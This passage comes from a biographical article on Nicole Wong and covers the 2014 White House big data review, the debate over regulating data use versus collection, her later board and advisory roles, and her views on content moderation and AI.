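American law lets people find out why a lender or employer turned them down and correct mistakes in the data behind the decision. But companies had begun to sell scores that rated people's finances, job security or health, and many of these scores fell outside the laws on credit reports. A landlord or employer who relied on one could turn someone away without the person learning why. The scores could also reproduce redlining, the banks' old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, because an address can stand in for race even when a program doesn't use race.

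Wong and her co-authors described two cases in detail. The first was Street Bump, an app developed by Boston that used a phone's motion sensor to report bumps in the road. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to have smartphones, so the app could have directed repairs to richer areas. The city avoided this by giving the app first to road inspectors, who covered every district. The second was E-Verify, a federal database for checking whether new employees may work in the United States. A 2009 evaluation found that it initially failed to confirm 0.3% of citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens who were entitled to work.

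Both cases show how a system can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. But neither involves a lender or landlord, so the finding on housing and credit was a warning about the harm scores could cause, with little evidence that they had already caused any.

The administration followed up on this recommendation without waiting for Congress. Its February 2015 progress report stressed civil rights. Wade Henderson, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of rights groups, praised that emphasis in the group's *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* (2015). In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission and the White House each published another report on big data and discrimination. President Trump reversed the policy in April 2025, when he ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without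 proof of intent, the kind of case that had most concerned Wong and her co-authors.

### Regulating use or collection

Since the 1970s, American privacy practice had relied on notice and consent, in which an organisation tells people what data it will collect and they agree. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside scientists and engineers, studied the technology alongside Podesta's review. Its report, *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), advised the government to focus more on how organisations use data and less on how they collect and analyse it.

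The council first argued that a regulator cannot tell, when data is collected, which of it is sensitive and needs protection. Cameras and other sensors usually pick up more than their owners need. Harmless-looking records can also reveal private facts when combined, perhaps by a method invented after the data was collected.

The usual privacy protections had also weakened. Analysts could often work out who was behind anonymous records, and nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of a file. Consent relied on privacy notices, and the council wrote that "only in some fantasy world do users actually read these notices". Limiting data collection would mean losing benefits such as better medical research.

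On this view, harm happens when somebody acts on the data, for example to refuse a person a job or insurance. The law could identify and punish that act, and software could help by attaching rules to data and recording who used it. PCAST did not expect technology to be enough without legal penalties. It also accepted that controls on collection could work in clearly private settings, such as a health questionnaire.

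Two members of the council's working group had an interest in the outcome. Eric Schmidt was Google's executive chairman, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, had just published an article making the same argument. Two university computer scientists chaired the group, and its technical points do not depend on who made them, but the advice suited companies that collected a great deal of data.

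Privacy advocates objected most to the idea that mass collection was inevitable. Alvaro Bedoya and David Vladeck (2014), of Georgetown University's law school, answered the Commerce Department's consultation with examples of choices companies had made about collecting data. Facebook had built a database of users' faces without asking them, and European regulators made it delete the European entries. Google offered face recognition only to users who opted in. Shops that tracked customers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals had to buy equipment to do so, and Apple was about to block the technique.

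They also argued, using the council's own reasoning, that if nobody can foresee what data will reveal, nobody can list forbidden uses in advance. Society may also take decades to recognise a use as harmful. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau told the War Department where Japanese Americans lived, block by block. The bureau's role became known only in 2000. A ban on harmful uses would not have helped Japanese Americans, because their own government considered the use legitimate.

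Bedoya and Vladeck also wanted limits on use, as a backup to limits on collection. The retailer Target had worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. It would have had the purchase records anyway, so only a rule about their use could have stopped it. They conceded that the choice between limiting collection and limiting use was partly a false one. EFF, the Consumer Federation of America and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Big Data* likewise called for people to keep control over collection.

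Podesta's group was more cautious than the council, though critics tended to treat the two White House reports as one. The group thought notice and consent adequate for most ordinary dealings between customers and companies, supported tools for refusing online tracking, and asked only whether focusing more on how data is used would work better for big data. Its position was still awkward, because the 2012 principles it wanted to make law included limits on collection. Thomas Lenard, president of the Technology Policy Institute, pointed this out in the institute's *White House Privacy Reports Challenge Privacy Bill of Rights* (2014).

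The council's argument was stronger for sensors and inferences, which people often have no real chance to refuse, while Bedoya and Vladeck's was stronger wherever a company must decide to build a system before it can collect anything. The 2015 draft bill included limits on both collection and use, but it never became law, so neither approach was tested.

### Authorship and departure

Nextgov's *Nicole Wong leaving OSTP* (2014) credited Wong with "lead authorship" of the big data report, while IAPP's *Nicole Wong To Leave White House* said only that she had worked on it. Podesta, commerce secretary Penny Pritzker, energy secretary Ernest Moniz, science adviser John Holdren and economic adviser Jeffrey Zients signed the report's opening letter. Wong did not, but an appendix names her as one of four "principal staff authors", along with R. David Edelman, Christopher Kirchhoff and Kristina Costa.

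The list is not alphabetical, so Wong's place at the top gives some support to Nextgov's description, though it may also reflect her rank. The senior officials took responsibility for the conclusions, and nothing shows which passages she drafted, so the report is weak evidence of her personal views on questions such as the use and collection of data.

Wong's last day at OSTP was 15 August 2014, and she then moved back to California. Park praised her "major contributions to big data, privacy, and Internet policy". The following month the White House gave the title of deputy chief technology officer to Macgillivray, who had been Twitter's general counsel when Wong worked there.

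## Advising, teaching and board work since 2014

After leaving the White House, Wong worked through her own consultancy, NWong Strategies, instead of returning to a company's legal department. She has also held board seats, advisory posts and a visiting professorship. She was the consultancy's principal by 2018, according to a conference biography from that year.

### NWong Strategies

The consultancy helps fast-growing technology companies deal with privacy rules, content disputes and regulators in several countries. Wong did similar work as a product counsel, but she now works from outside the companies, where consultants rarely have more say in a product's design than law firms do.

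Wong's 2018 biography mentions only privacy and regulation. Later versions add content, and Wellesley College's version also adds AI governance, the rules and checks a company applies to the AI it builds or uses. Credo AI's speaker page for a 2024 summit doesn't include the term "AI governance". The Wellesley version is undated, but it doesn't mention that Wong became chair at Mozilla in early 2025, so she probably began advertising AI work in about 2024.

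None of these biographies names a client. Wong told Recode in September 2018 only that she consulted "for some companies", and Podchaser's notes to a 2019 interview list the subjects as privacy, security and big data. Her advisory posts include two investment firms, Refactor Capital and Insight Partners, but the companies they invest in are not necessarily her clients.

### Boards, advisory posts and teaching

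A member of a governing board votes on an organisation's budget and strategy and helps to choose and, if necessary, dismiss its chief executive. Board members have legal duties to the organisation but do not run it day to day. An adviser has no vote, and the organisation can ignore the advice. A visiting professor teaches for a limited period and does not help govern the college.

| Organisation | What it does | Wong's role | Dates on record | Status in 2026 |
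|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | Owns the company that makes the Firefox browser; campaigns and gives grants | Board member, then chair | Board from about 2017; chair from early 2025 | Confirmed |
| Filecoin Foundation | Supports a data storage network that uses a cryptocurrency | Board member | April 2021 to at least 2024 | Ended by June |
| WITNESS | Trains people to record human rights abuses on video | Board member, later adviser | Board by 2018; adviser after April 2021 | Unconfirmed |
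| Friends of Global Voices | Supports citizen journalism around the world | Board chair | By 2018 to at least 2021 | Probably ended |
| Open Technology Fund | Pays for tools that help people get round internet censorship | Board member | By 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| CalMatters | Reports on California politics as a non-profit | Board member | About 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Albright Stonebridge Group | Advises businesses on foreign governments and markets | Senior adviser | After 2014 to at least December 2025 | Unconfirmed |
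| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects federal networks and helps protect essential services | Adviser | About 2024 | Probably ended |
| Albright Institute, Wellesley College | Prepares students for work in global affairs | Visiting professor | About 2024 | Probably ended |

Mozilla is the only organisation whose own 2026 lists confirm her role. Wong had been on the foundation's board for eight years when Mozilla announced that she would succeed Mitchell Baker, one of its founders, as chair. In the same announcement, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, warned of "major headwinds" in its finances and set out plans to raise new income from advertising and online fundraising and to invest in open-source AI. His account is not evidence of Wong's own views on advertising or AI. In May 2026 the *Foundation* page on Mozilla's public wiki listed her as chair and as a member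 of the board's program committee.

The Mozilla Foundation's leadership page still listed Wong in July 2026, but with a biography several years old. It places her on the board of WITNESS, where she has since become an adviser. WITNESS announced on 4 May of an unstated year that she had joined its board, and still described her as a board member in a 2018 notice about the Recode interview. Its later profile of her lists her as an adviser and also mentions the Filecoin Foundation, whose board she joined in April 2021, according to TMCnet's *Filecoin Foundation and Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web Expand Boards* (2021).

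Wong's Filecoin seat has since ended. Credo AI's page still listed it in 2024, but she is not among the five directors on the Filecoin Foundation's own list of June 2026. Her CISA role has probably ended too, because the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent, dismissed the members of its advisory committees in January 2025.

The Open Technology Fund is most clearly connected to her earlier work, since it spends money from Congress on much of what she asked Congress to fund in 2010.

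Some of the remaining posts are hard to date. The Wellesley biography lists her as an adviser to the Trust & Safety Professional Association, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Tech Talent Project, which helps government recruit technologists. An older biography from the Center for a New American Security lists the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the philanthropic funder Luminate and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The Wellesley biography omits all three, so she had probably left them. DGA Group's page is good evidence that she was still a senior adviser there in December 2025, but it is less reliable about the rest of her career. It says that in 2013 she "led the integration of technology and data across the government", which was not her job.

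### The Biden transition

In November 2020 President-elect Joe Biden's transition team appointed Wong, who had worked at OSTP, to the group reviewing that office and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Agency review teams study an agency's staff, budget and unfinished business and brief its incoming leaders, but cannot make decisions for it. Biden's teams could not officially meet agencies until 23 November, when the Trump administration formally recognised the transition. There is no public record of what Wong recommended.

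### Privacy and fairness

The IAPP gave Wong its Privacy Leadership Award in 2021. In her remarks, reported in Duball's *Nicole Wong receives 2021 IAPP Privacy Leadership Award*, she said that a privacy specialist should look at the whole product, the regulations around it and, above all, what users and the public expect.

She also named two lessons of the 2014 big data review that she still considered urgent. The first was that people felt "a profound asymmetry of power" between themselves and the companies that held their data. The second was that, when asked what worried them, people often spoke less about surveillance than about being overlooked or refused an opportunity because of information about them. Wong called this the difference between data privacy and data fairness. A company can keep its records secure and still use them to turn people away. Because the review's report was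 written jointly, these remarks are better evidence than the report that Wong herself was concerned about discrimination.

Her suggestions were less developed. She praised work on data trusts, in which a trustee manages people's data for them. She also praised American cities for setting up privacy commissions and task forces on automated decisions. Such bodies have a mixed record. Oakland's privacy commission reviews surveillance equipment before the city council votes on it, but members of New York City's task force complained that officials would not tell them which systems the city used. Wong also welcomed decentralised storage, which the Filecoin network provides, in the year she joined the foundation's board.

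### Slower products

Wong made her fullest proposal on product design in the Recode interview. She recalled that when she joined Google, its engineers designed search around comprehensiveness, relevance and speed. In the mid-2000s social networks and behavioural advertising brought different priorities. Speed remained, but personalisation replaced relevance, so services showed people more of what they liked, which did not necessarily answer their question. Companies also pursued engagement, or keeping people on the site, and outrageous material did this best. Google helped to bring about the change she described, because it took up behavioural advertising while she worked there.

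She suggested starting again with accuracy, authenticity and context, and compared the idea to the slow food movement. She acknowledged that news of the Ferguson protests, Black Lives Matter or the Tahrir Square uprising might then have spread more slowly. A service that holds back unverified reports will also hold back true ones, which most harms people whom newspapers and broadcasters ignore. Wong accepted that drawback, but she had no answer to the commercial problem. She could not imagine a company delaying a launch until it understood the ethical consequences.

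Wong said that technology companies needed more sociologists, and that a social product would be better if women and marginalised people helped to design it and could say what felt dangerous to them. IAPP's *Former US CTO discusses state of the internet* quotes her complaint that government had too few "technologically capable, savvy people".

### Who decides what stays up

Wong's public comments since 2014 have mostly been in interviews, usually about content moderation. She appeared on Lawfare's podcast episode *Content Moderation's Original 'Decider'* (2022) and on an episode released after December 2022 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. The Knight episode also features Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, and contains more useful disagreement than the Lawfare one.

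In 2018 Wong doubted that the methods she had used at Google could still work. Her staff there had passed difficult items to her, and she could spend a day on one and ask colleagues in India what it meant there. By 2018, she had heard, reviewers had four or five seconds per item. Facebook was also trying to apply one set of rules everywhere, so a contractor in the Philippines might judge a post written by an American and visible in Turkey.

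She therefore thought it unreasonable to demand that companies make no mistakes, and said she had probably made "inconsistent, bad decisions" herself. But she told Recode she would probably have banned the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones earlier than the several platforms that had done so the month before.

Wong was wary of proposals to allow only users who had verified their identity and to ban whole categories of material. She called these the tools of authoritarian governments and argued that if a company built them for the United States, China, Russia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia would demand them too. She applied similar reasoning to reports that Google might return to China. She still defended Google's decisions to enter in 2006 and leave in 2010, but pointed out that it had originally planned to have no signed-in users there, so that it could never have to hand one over.

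Wong thought the existing legal categories did not fit social networks, which were neither quite media companies nor a "dumb pipe". She suggested finding a new designation but did not say what it should require. In the Knight interview she called them "private parks" rather than public squares. The First Amendment does not bind their owners, and she questioned whether the law should impose a public square's obligations on them just because people find them useful. She thought society could choose to build a public square instead.

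Wong also did not want one person to decide for each platform, though she had once come close to doing that job. She wondered whether the answer might be many platforms, each with its own rules. Stamos described a serious drawback. After the large companies banned Donald Trump in January 2021, he said, radical groups moved to more permissive sites and kept a milder presence on the big ones. Having more platforms may suit most users but make those groups harder to deal with.

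### Machines and moral choices

Wong has said little in public about AI beyond its use in moderation, the labelling of bots and competition with China.

Her main argument is against relying on AI to moderate content. After Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly told Congress in 2018 that AI would help Facebook with harmful content, she objected that a company that left such decisions to it had "delegated your morality to a machine". She repeated the point to the Knight Institute, asking whether AI could make these decisions and whether people should want it to. AI has since improved so much that there is much less reason to doubt its ability, but whether people should want it to make these decisions does not depend on how capable it is.

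The strongest reply is that, as Zuckerberg told Congress, no number of employees could review everything. Evelyn Douek, the law professor who presented the Knight episode, calculated that Facebook removed about 23,339 items a minute in the third quarter of 2022, or roughly 34 million a day. Stamos proposed that software handle the nearly certain cases and people decide the rest. Wong accepts some of this. As an outside lawyer, she had reviewed suspected child abuse images that a client printed out and put in an envelope, and she called modern detection tools "a huge step" forward.

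Stamos also estimated that companies' staff agree on perhaps 99% of their moderation work. If 1% of Facebook's removals needed real judgement, that would be about 340,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, some 350 people could decide them in an eight-hour shift, but if each case took a day, as Wong's sometimes did, Facebook would need about 340,000 people. The true number would be higher, because this leaves out posts that reviewers considered and kept. People could therefore make quick decisions at this scale, but not the careful ones Wong has in mind. Her principle is more practical for writing the rules, choosing how certain the software must be and settling the hardest cases.

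Wong also wanted companies to label bots, including automated voices, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Later the same month, California passed a narrower law covering bots that try to sell something or influence a vote. But to label bots, a company must first tell them from people, and the simplest way is to verify users, which Wong opposed.

Wong worried that China's government, which could impose facial recognition on everyone, would collect more data for training AI than American and European companies, which had to ask for consent. This was truer of Europe than of the United States, where only a few states required consent for face data. She wanted other countries to agree on acceptable uses of AI through international bodies, and did not propose weakening the consent rules. She expected China to stay outside any agreement.
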